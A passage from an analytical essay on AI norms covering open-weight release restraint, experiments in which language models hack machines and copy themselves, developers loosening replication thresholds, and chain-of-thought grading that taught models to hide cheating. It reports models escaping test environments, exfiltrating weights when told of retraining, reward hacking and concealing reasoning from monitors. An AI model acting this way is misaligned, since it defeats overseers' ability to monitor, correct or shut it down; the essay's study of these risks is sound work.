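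The best evidence of conscience comes from employees. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These employees stand to gain financially from the releases they oppose, so their objections are harder to dismiss than a company's public statements. However, they spoke anonymously, which suggests they still saw a risk in objecting openly.

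Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. A norm against release could then make internal use look safe, an example of the permissive effect that Tannenwald describes. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

There is less evidence of restraint among open-weight developers. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 by nine months and gpt-oss by a few weeks, but eventually published both. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, but the model still altered an outside company's systems during a security test. By August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version.

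The closest case is MiniMax, a Chinese start-up that launched its M4 model in December 2026. In the company's own tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public release and said it would provide them only to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). It therefore withheld capabilities it had already built, even though an open-weight company gains users by publishing its best work.

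MiniMax and Moonshot may also have been thinking about the law. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that look for software flaws. Publishing a model online might count as exporting it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and security in a July speech, and that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to show that it can do so responsibly. There still seems to be no public case of an open-weight developer that finished a model, judged it too dangerous and permanently withheld all of it.

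### A norm against skipping the tests

Openly releasing model weights is not taboo. Developers announce it proudly, and the US and Chinese governments have both praised it. The four questions are more useful for examining the narrower norm of testing a powerful model before releasing it.

Some companies have passed up releases that were feasible and would have benefited them. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview more widely, and MiniMax could have published the full M4. Companies mostly cite risk, and their reasons leave room to release the same capabilities later. Individuals use moral language more often. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons may exceed the harm, but still calls publishing it a "unilateral and aggressive" act unless an impartial body has made the decision.

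The reaction to breaches is hard to judge because people disagree about what would count as one. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and in late September Anthropic published a report calling the model a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants the United States to build more open models, then argued about whether such models are dangerous. If the testing norm were well established, critics would first have asked what tests Z.ai had run and whether it had ignored the results.

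Companies have lost some sales and a few months by showing restraint, but no developer has yet had to give up its main product. DeepSeek may be the first to face the choice of whether to do so. It has built its reputation on publishing its best models, but under its own policy it would have to keep the weights private if a model reached the frontier in a dangerous field without a sufficient margin of safety.

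## Building AI systems that copy themselves

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing to agree on what AI systems should never do. They included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won computer science's highest award. The first item in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Two years later, researchers told a freely downloadable model to break into a weakly protected computer and set up a working copy of itself there. It succeeded in 16 of 59 attempts.

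Researchers worry about self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself, because it could make the system very hard to switch off. A developer can shut down a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but if the model has spread, somebody has to find and disable every copy. Self-replication also looks like a promising subject for a taboo because a rule against it is short, people already dislike computer viruses, and few honest businesses need a product that spreads by itself.

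### A red line with a deadline

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions for AI and ways to enforce them. More than 300 prominent people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

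The organisers list self-replication only as an example of a possible red line, and say the campaign does not endorse any particular line. That probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree about the details. It also means nobody who signed the call has promised anything about self-replication by signing.

Governments have not reached the agreement, and less than a month remains. The organisers had hoped that countries would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to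 Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal with a deadline in late 2027. Although the landmine ban succeeded without the United States, an AI agreement would be much weaker without it because most frontier developers work there.

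Existing law covers part of the problem. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, whether a person or a program does it. In 1990 an American court convicted Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released one of the first internet worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next). An AI system that copies itself to a server it has rented and paid for breaks no such law. The European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should consider, but it does not forbid building such models.

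### Four different acts

The Beijing wording runs together several things that people might object to:

- A developer builds a model that is able to copy itself. The developer may not have intended this, because the ability comes with general skill at programming and running computers.
- A researcher tests for the ability by telling a model to copy itself on a closed network.
- A model copies itself although nobody told it to.
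- A person deliberately releases a system that copies itself.

Read literally, the Beijing statement prohibits the ability to self-copy, which is the hardest of the four to prohibit because developers would have to withhold skills that customers pay for. Its signatories also called for more testing and put the burden on developers to show that their models will not violate the prohibition, so they clearly did not regard tests as violations.

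The scientists also put copying and improving in the same sentence, although developers openly use AI to improve AI and compete to do it faster. A norm against copying alone would be easier to defend.

Even the word "copying" needs a definition. Many companies now sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer. These agents routinely start helper agents to share the work, usually without the user approving each one. Hardly anyone calls this self-replication, because the helpers run on the developer's computers, where the developer can stop them. But a rule that required human approval for every new copy would forbid agents from starting helpers this way.

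### What the experiments found

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that two open-weight models had copied themselves without human help. In March 2025, they reported that 11 of the 32 systems tested in a larger study could do the same. The models already had access to the computer they copied themselves to. They had to find their own files, move them and start the new copy, all routine work for anyone who runs servers. Whether this counts as self-replication depends on whether one thinks the hard part is making the copy or getting a computer to put it on.

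Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who designed the *RepliBench* tests for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, took a broader view and divided the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up the copy, and keeping it running. They concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat but succeeded at many of the component tasks. AISI also cautioned that a model that succeeded at every task might still fail to combine them.

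Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested a longer sequence in a single run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model had to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family copied themselves. Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead, because users can't access the weights of Claude and GPT models.

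| Model doing the copying | Runs in which it refused | Successes in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
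| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The highest figure, 81 percent, is not for self-replication in the strict sense, because Claude Opus 4.6 installed somebody else's model. It does show that the skills exist and that they improved quickly, from 6 percent to 81 percent in nine months. The best result for strict self-replication is from Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that runs on a single data-centre chip.

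In another trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

The researchers had made the target computers easy to break into. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and stored its login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the model where to find its target. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding suitable computers, because few machines on the internet have both the necessary chips and a flaw that these models can exploit. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study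 finds* quotes a security specialist who says that moving the models' enormous files around a monitored network would look suspicious. He worries more about human attackers who use AI.

### A worm on television boxes

Small models would not need data-centre chips to spread. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic studied this possibility in October 2026. Their account, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggests that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

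The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-weight Google model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the split model's speed as 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is roughly a short word. In a third, the researchers asked several open-weight models to spread through eight simulated devices. Only Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is much larger than the models they were worried about, completed every step, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials.

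Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate on the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

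Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software had started the models and told them to spread, and the target devices asked for no password. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged most of this. They called their result an upper bound on success in the real world, and disclosed that the model directing the spread ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Somebody could therefore have stopped the whole worm by turning off that server, which a real replicator is supposed to prevent. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model carrying out the whole process itself. But in the earlier Palisade trials, which used larger models, each copy ran on the machine it had taken over, so part of this objection doesn't apply to them.

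Such a worm might not achieve much at first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would take a day or more. Criminals have used ordinary malware to build a network of more than two million infected devices, but even a network that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 top Nvidia chips. Internet providers could also notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate.

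### Copying without being asked

In both the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, a person told the model to copy itself. The evidence that models copy themselves without being told to is weaker. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when their work came under pressure and they controlled a cluster of computers. In other tests, models that were told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere. When researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, it tried to take its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise.

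Researchers designed these situations to produce the behaviour. AISI tested models' replication skills without such triggers and saw no spontaneous attempts, even though their success rate on the tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

A norm can't restrain a model in the way it restrained Eisenhower's advisers, but developers can train models to refuse. In the Palisade trials, GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. When the Qwen models refused, they mostly cited "unauthorized access", so the break-in seems to have prompted the refusals. A model trained this way might still copy itself onto a computer it had permission to use. The refusals were also inconsistent, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

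### How developers changed their rules

The organisers of the Global Call cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice, but two of those frameworks have moved away from red lines on replication.

Under Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, a model's ability to replicate would trigger a stricter set of security measures and safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would no longer automatically require the safeguards. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could do software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. Anthropic saw this ability as an early sign of several dangers, including models that earn money to run copies of themselves. Air and colleagues report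 that the February 2026 version dropped replication from the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month names sabotage as its first threat from models that act on their own.

In its first framework, of December 2023, OpenAI assigned its highest risk level to any model that could survive and replicate in the outside world with little human help. The company promised not to develop such a model further until it had reduced the danger. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of "research categories", which don't delay a release. It explained that these abilities could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

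These are reasonable arguments about consequences. A model that can copy itself but do nothing else harmful is mainly a nuisance, and a company with limited staff may learn more by testing for hacking or sabotage. A taboo works differently, because people who hold one regard the act as wrong in itself, without asking whether it meets five criteria.

The timing is also a reason for suspicion. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on gene splicing after years of experiments without accidents, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed theirs while tests showed models getting better at replication. A strict threshold would soon have started to constrain the companies, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as Anthropic's new framework and might well have crossed it. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, and Anthropic had made its first change more than a year earlier,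 when models were still poor at replication.

### Automaton and the price of boasting

In February 2026 a developer who uses the name Sigil announced what he called the first AI to earn its own living, improve itself and make copies of itself with no human involved. He was claiming to have built almost exactly what the Beijing scientists had asked everyone not to build. The project, called Automaton, was meant to pay its own costs with cryptocurrency. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that Sigil presented it as the birth of superintelligent life and the start of a new era of the web.

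Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his reasons. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning that people would have less chance to correct what AI does. He wrote that this would produce worthless content for now, but would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

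Few people's criticism could have hurt Sigil more than Buterin's, because he is one of the most admired figures in the community that Sigil was trying to impress. Buterin criticised the project's direction, when he could reasonably have just doubted that it worked. EtherWorld points out that many supposedly autonomous agents depend on a model that a company hosts, and a copy of such an agent is only a copy of the program that calls the model. The company can therefore cut off every copy at once. Automaton may have crossed the red line more in its advertising than in practice.

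Sigil does not seem to have faced any consequences beyond the criticism. Sigil had announced the project triumphantly under his usual name, whereas He Jiankui had hidden his work on embryos. This suggests Sigil expected admiration. Criticism from a famous opponent can also bring users to a project like this. The number of people who ran Automaton after the rebuke would be a better measure of the norm's strength than the number who applauded Buterin.

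Buterin could only disapprove. On the same day, he promoted a change to Ethereum that would get valid transactions accepted quickly even if powerful participants tried to block them. That would protect a self-copying AI with a wallet as well as people facing censorship. Paul Berg's colleagues could deny a careless biologist materials, and later the NIH could deny him money. The companies that sell an AI agent access to a model or rent it a server are best placed to do something similar.

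### Does publishing the experiments help?

AI researchers who warn about self-replication demonstrate it, which means doing a version of what they want others to avoid. This gives them better evidence than biologists who oppose mirror bacteria have. Those biologists argue from theory, because creating the bacteria to measure the danger would itself break the taboo.

Frightening publicity can strengthen a norm even when it is exaggerated, as forecasts about poison gas did after the First World War. Demonstrations can also make a distant danger seem real, as the first blinding lasers did when they went on sale. Before 2024, self-replicating AI was an idea in policy documents, but governments can now read how often AI systems succeed in copying themselves.

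But a warning that seems exaggerated can lead people to discount later ones, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 probably did. Much of the reaction to the television-box study was sceptical. The Dispute Index lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register among those who shared Kurtzer's objections and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. None of them seems to have said that Anthropic should not have built a worm, which suggests that people accept testing as normal.

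Repeated experiments may weaken a norm against AI self-replication, whereas the nuclear taboo grew stronger with repeated restraint. Each published demonstration could make the next one less remarkable, particularly if nothing bad follows. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". This is sensible security advice, but it also implies that someone will break the norm.

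Palisade put its experimental code and instructions online, which lets other researchers check the results but also gives a head start to anyone who wants to build a similar system. A team led from the University of Toronto built a different AI worm and did not disclose which model it used, according to Scientific American. Withholding more detail, as the Toronto team did, seems better for the norm because governments can act on success rates and a description of the safeguards without having working code. But it also means outsiders have to take more on trust, and critics like Kurtzer already suspect that researchers arrange their experiments to succeed.

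### Which act could become taboo?

There is little sign that anyone has given up something valuable. Developers make money by charging for access to their models and don't want to lose control of them, so in promising not to release a self-copying model they give up about as little as the United States did with its anti-satellite pledge. They would give up far more by limiting the ability itself, because the same skills make an agent useful for ordinary computer work, and they have not accepted such limits.

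People who object to building AI systems that copy themselves mostly cite the risk of losing control. Buterin's "this is wrong" is the closest the debate has come to plain moral condemnation, and even he also explained the consequences.

How people react to a breach depends on the act. Z.ai signed the Global Call and then made the only open-weight model to complete Anthropic's copying test. Critics of that study objected to Anthropic's methods but did not accuse Z.ai of breaking a commitment. This was a breach under the literal Beijing wording, but people treated it as a benchmark result. Deliberately releasing self-copying software draws a stronger reaction. Buterin rebuked Automaton, and Robert Morris was convicted, though his reputation later recovered enough for him to become a professor at MIT.

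Developers loosened their replication thresholds before the thresholds had stopped any product, so a rule against building systems that can copy themselves is already failing. A rule against deliberately releasing such a system has better prospects, because it concerns a choice by an identifiable person and extends a dislike of computer viruses that most programmers already share. Pressure to break it may come from people who mean well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that humans may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He does not say that these defenders would copy themselves, but defenders that couldn't would be at a disadvantage against hostile agents that could.

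## Grading an AI model's written reasoning during training

Researchers at the leading AI companies broadly agree that a developer should not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. No law forbids the practice, and outsiders can't check whether a company follows the rule. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had broken it by accident, and none argued that the rule didn't matter. This norm is stronger than the ones against publishing weights or building systems that can copy themselves. But newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, so the norm may soon protect less.

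### Why hide the reasoning from the grader?

Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another AI model that judges the work.

A grader that sees only the answer gives the model no reason to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models often write something like "Let's hack" in their reasoning before they cheat on a task.

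If the grader can also read the reasoning, a model loses points when its reasoning mentions a trick. It can avoid the penalty by dropping either the trick or the mention of it. If the grader can't spot the trick in the answer, the model scores higher by still using the trick but leaving it out of its reasoning. A developer that penalises such reasoning may therefore end up with a model that behaves no better and whose reasoning no longer shows what it is doing.

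OpenAI researchers tested this in March 2025 with a model that was learning to fix software. The model had found ways to pass tests without solving the problem, such as making the test program quit early. A second model caught this cheating far more accurately when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the first model's score. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. At first the model became more capable and cheated no more than before, so a developer that stopped there would have thought the method worked. With further training, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating.

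### From an experiment to a norm

Some people had worried about this long before the experiment. In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that people had speculated about it in internal discussions since at least 2023.

In its paper, OpenAI recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of the most capable models, but hoped that someone would find a safe way to train on it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique" and told developers never to use it. His rule also forbids training on the results of any other method of finding out what a model is doing, such as examining its internal activity. It has the form of a taboo because it forbids the act regardless of amount or purpose.

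Many of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were hopeful. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, thanked OpenAI, said he hoped other companies would follow, and noted that Anthropic had said it had the same policy. Yudkowsky said the recommendation was wiser than he had expected, but wondered whether OpenAI would abandon it once a competitor chose the easier approach. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it was probably better not to train on the reasoning, but warned that a clever enough deceptive model could leave its plans out of the reasoning anyway.

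Four months after the experiment, Korbak and his co-authors published their position paper. The 41 authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They spoke for themselves, not their employers. They called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure how readable it is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

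Korbak and colleagues listed grading the reasoning as one of several practices that might spoil it, alongside new model designs and much longer training, but they did not ask for a ban. They also said a developer might be justified in grading the reasoning if doing so made a model's behaviour dramatically better and its reasoning only slightly less informative. So the researchers who train the models described a precaution rather than the taboo the newsletter announced. None of the paper's authors worked for a Chinese developer or for Elon Musk's xAI, and there is little public evidence about what those companies do.

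### Anthropic's 8 percent

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that it does "not train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring, with two exceptions". Anthropic's list of exceptions is a sign that a norm exists, as is the American explanation for keeping landmines in South Korea.

One exception was a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the grading code in about 8 percent of training episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected training on operating a computer through its screen, on office work, and on a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without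 showing it.

Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones. The other exception was that a filter with access to the older models' reasoning had helped select some of those transcripts.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier lapses at Anthropic. Graders had seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to graders in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that Anthropic should have fixed its procedures after that error. Guessing as an outsider at how Anthropic works, Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken someone a few hours, and that preventing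 it in Mythos Preview would have taken one person about two weeks.

Redwood also guessed that the cause was many groups inside Anthropic building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them kept the reasoning from the grader. If that is right, the policy had the same weakness as the submarine rules that Legro studied. Anthropic's policy seems to have been sincere, but it was not part of the routine of the people writing the grading code.

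Commenters on Redwood's post disagreed about whether the error could have done any harm. One said that a program checking whether Claude had completed an office task would not take Claude's reasoning into account. Another replied that an AI grader would naturally give a lower score to a model whose reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Anthropic's document partly supports the second commenter, because it says the reasoning sometimes reached models that judge quality. A third, citing Anthropic's later documentation, wrote that the error had affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8. According to this commenter, the reduction made no significant difference to how well the model could hide a secret task, which suggests that the damage was small.

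### OpenAI searches its old training runs

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically, ran it on past training, and found that AI graders had read the reasoning of several recent models while scoring them, the same mistake Anthropic had made. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

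OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft of its findings and changed it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two kinds of evidence that the models' reasoning was still informative. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. A measure of how much the reasoning reveals also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the accidental grading and saw no difference in that measure.

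Redwood's reviewer thought this removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the news had caused, but described how both kinds of evidence could miss a serious problem. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those attempts. The average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning it. The penalties would fall on 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent of the attempts, or about 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The reviewer argued that companies train on such a scale that even this tiny share could amount to more training than most published experiments use. The corrected figure weakens that argument somewhat, and the reviewer saw only about a 3 percent chance that the grading had suppressed something of this kind.

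Knowing the scale of OpenAI's training would help settle the question, but the company keeps it secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer found the analysis reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume the company picked its evidence to reassure them. Even Redwood had to rely on what OpenAI chose to share, whereas a seismologist in another country can check whether a government has tested a bomb.

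### Google's accidental experiment

The clearest evidence that the practice does harm comes from Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. The run was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
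|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. After Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model in a comparable run kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The effect was much larger than anything OpenAI found in its own models, probably because Google's grader penalised exactly the behaviour that the reasoning revealed.

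In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anca Dragan also co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

### What the confessions show

All three companies reported the grading themselves and called it a mistake, whereas He Jiankui hid his work on embryos from most of his peers. Outsiders could not have found most of the grading without the companies' help. OpenAI also searched for breaches of the norm in models it had already released, which a company indifferent to the norm would probably not have done.

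OpenAI and Anthropic both fixed their procedures. OpenAI's detection system should catch the next mistake early, and graders' exposure to the reasoning of Anthropic's models fell. But neither company seems to have withdrawn or retrained a model because graders had seen its reasoning. The biologist Axel Ullrich, by contrast, repeated his work after breaking the gene-splicing rules. Retraining a leading AI model would cost far more than repeating that work did, and the evidence of harm was weak.

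The critics were gentle. Redwood called Anthropic's procedures inadequate and warned that similar mistakes could be fatal with more powerful models, but it also thanked both companies for their openness. Gentle criticism makes sense when outsiders depend on companies to report their own mistakes, because a company that expects severe punishment will stop looking for them. But it also means that a company that breaks the norm suffers little more than embarrassment. Schneider's requirement that those who violate a taboo be penalized is difficult to combine with voluntary disclosure.

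Anthropic also had less at stake than its policy implied. Redwood points out that the company relies little on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, and that keeping that reasoning readable was therefore not a top priority. Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect whether the model is trying to do harm.

### Why this norm could form

Only a few companies do this kind of training on a large scale, and their safety researchers read each other's work and sign papers together. In this respect they resemble the gene-splicing biologists of 1974. The central rule is also easy to state, and people inside a company can easily check it by looking at whether the grader's input includes the reasoning.

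A company also benefits from keeping the rule, because it wants to know when its model has cheated. A coding agent that fakes its test results is a bad product. By contrast, the harm from a dangerous open-weight model would mostly fall on strangers, so the developer has less reason to care about it. Keeping the rule also requires little sacrifice, because companies already train very capable models by grading only their answers. A sceptic could fairly say that most of this restraint is self-interest.

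Companies can also gain from grading the reasoning, though, and Mowshowitz lists several temptations. A model whose reasoning looks good seems better behaved, and shorter reasoning is cheaper. Customers like to see how a model reached its answer, but a company that shows them the reasoning will want nothing embarrassing in it. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that companies show users the full text, even though users might notice problems.

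The rule is also less clear in borderline cases. If engineers read a model's reasoning, find that it is exploiting a badly written test, and fix the test, the next model will face tests with only the flaws that nobody noticed. OpenAI's 2025 paper suggested that this might gradually favour models whose reasoning reveals less, although the researchers had not seen it happen. Anthropic reported a filter on its examples as an exception, but another company might not consider that a breach.

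### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Some researchers want to train on reasoning deliberately. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose having the model answer the same question several times and rewarding each piece of reasoning for making its own answer more predictable than the reasoning from the other attempts does. The method doesn't check the text for bad intentions, so it doesn't train the model to get past such a check. Another part of the method discourages the model from changing what its words mean, because such changes could turn the reasoning into a private code.

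Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that they had trained to hide its failures on programming tasks. Before the new training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4 percent, while the false alarm rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding the model only for writing more raised the share of cheating caught to 3.9 percent. The training made the reasoning more useful to the monitor, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating and the result comes from one small model.

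*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also says that developers might have to intervene during training to keep reasoning readable. Mowshowitz's rule, taken literally, would prohibit the intervention that Anwar and colleagues propose, even though that intervention serves the rule's purpose.

A defender of the strict rule could answer with Schelling's idea of a focal point. "Never train on the reasoning" leaves nothing to argue about, while a rule against harmful training on it would let every team insist that its own grader was harmless. That is a good reason to distrust exceptions, especially inside a company racing to finish a model. But Anwar and colleagues suggest an almost equally clear rule, never to use a monitor's verdict as a reward. If their results hold for larger models, a norm forbidding their method would do more harm than good.

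### Other ways to lose readable reasoning

Training can distort a model's reasoning even if the developer hides all of that reasoning from the graders. The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if training teaches it to leave something out of its answers, it may leave it out of its reasoning too. A model can also pick up this habit from the transcripts of earlier models. Anthropic says its models learn from such transcripts, in a chain that goes back to models that "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning.

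Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's, and that the accidental grading is not the main reason. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity. Nobody knows how much of this omission comes from the 8 percent of episodes, from ordinary training, or from the model not needing to write the suspicion down.

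In its review of OpenAI's findings, Redwood therefore warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on this norm. A company could truthfully say that it doesn't grade its model's reasoning, while other parts of its training made that reasoning just as uninformative. This would be an example of what Tannenwald calls a permissive effect, in which a taboo against one practice makes others seem more acceptable.

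Changes in the models themselves are a more serious threat. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that lets it reveal less of its thinking. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) describes Astra as reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything. Kokotajlo had predicted something like this in 2025. He expected companies to find that models performed better when they didn't have to think in readable text, and he expected most companies to give up readable reasoning rather than fall behind.

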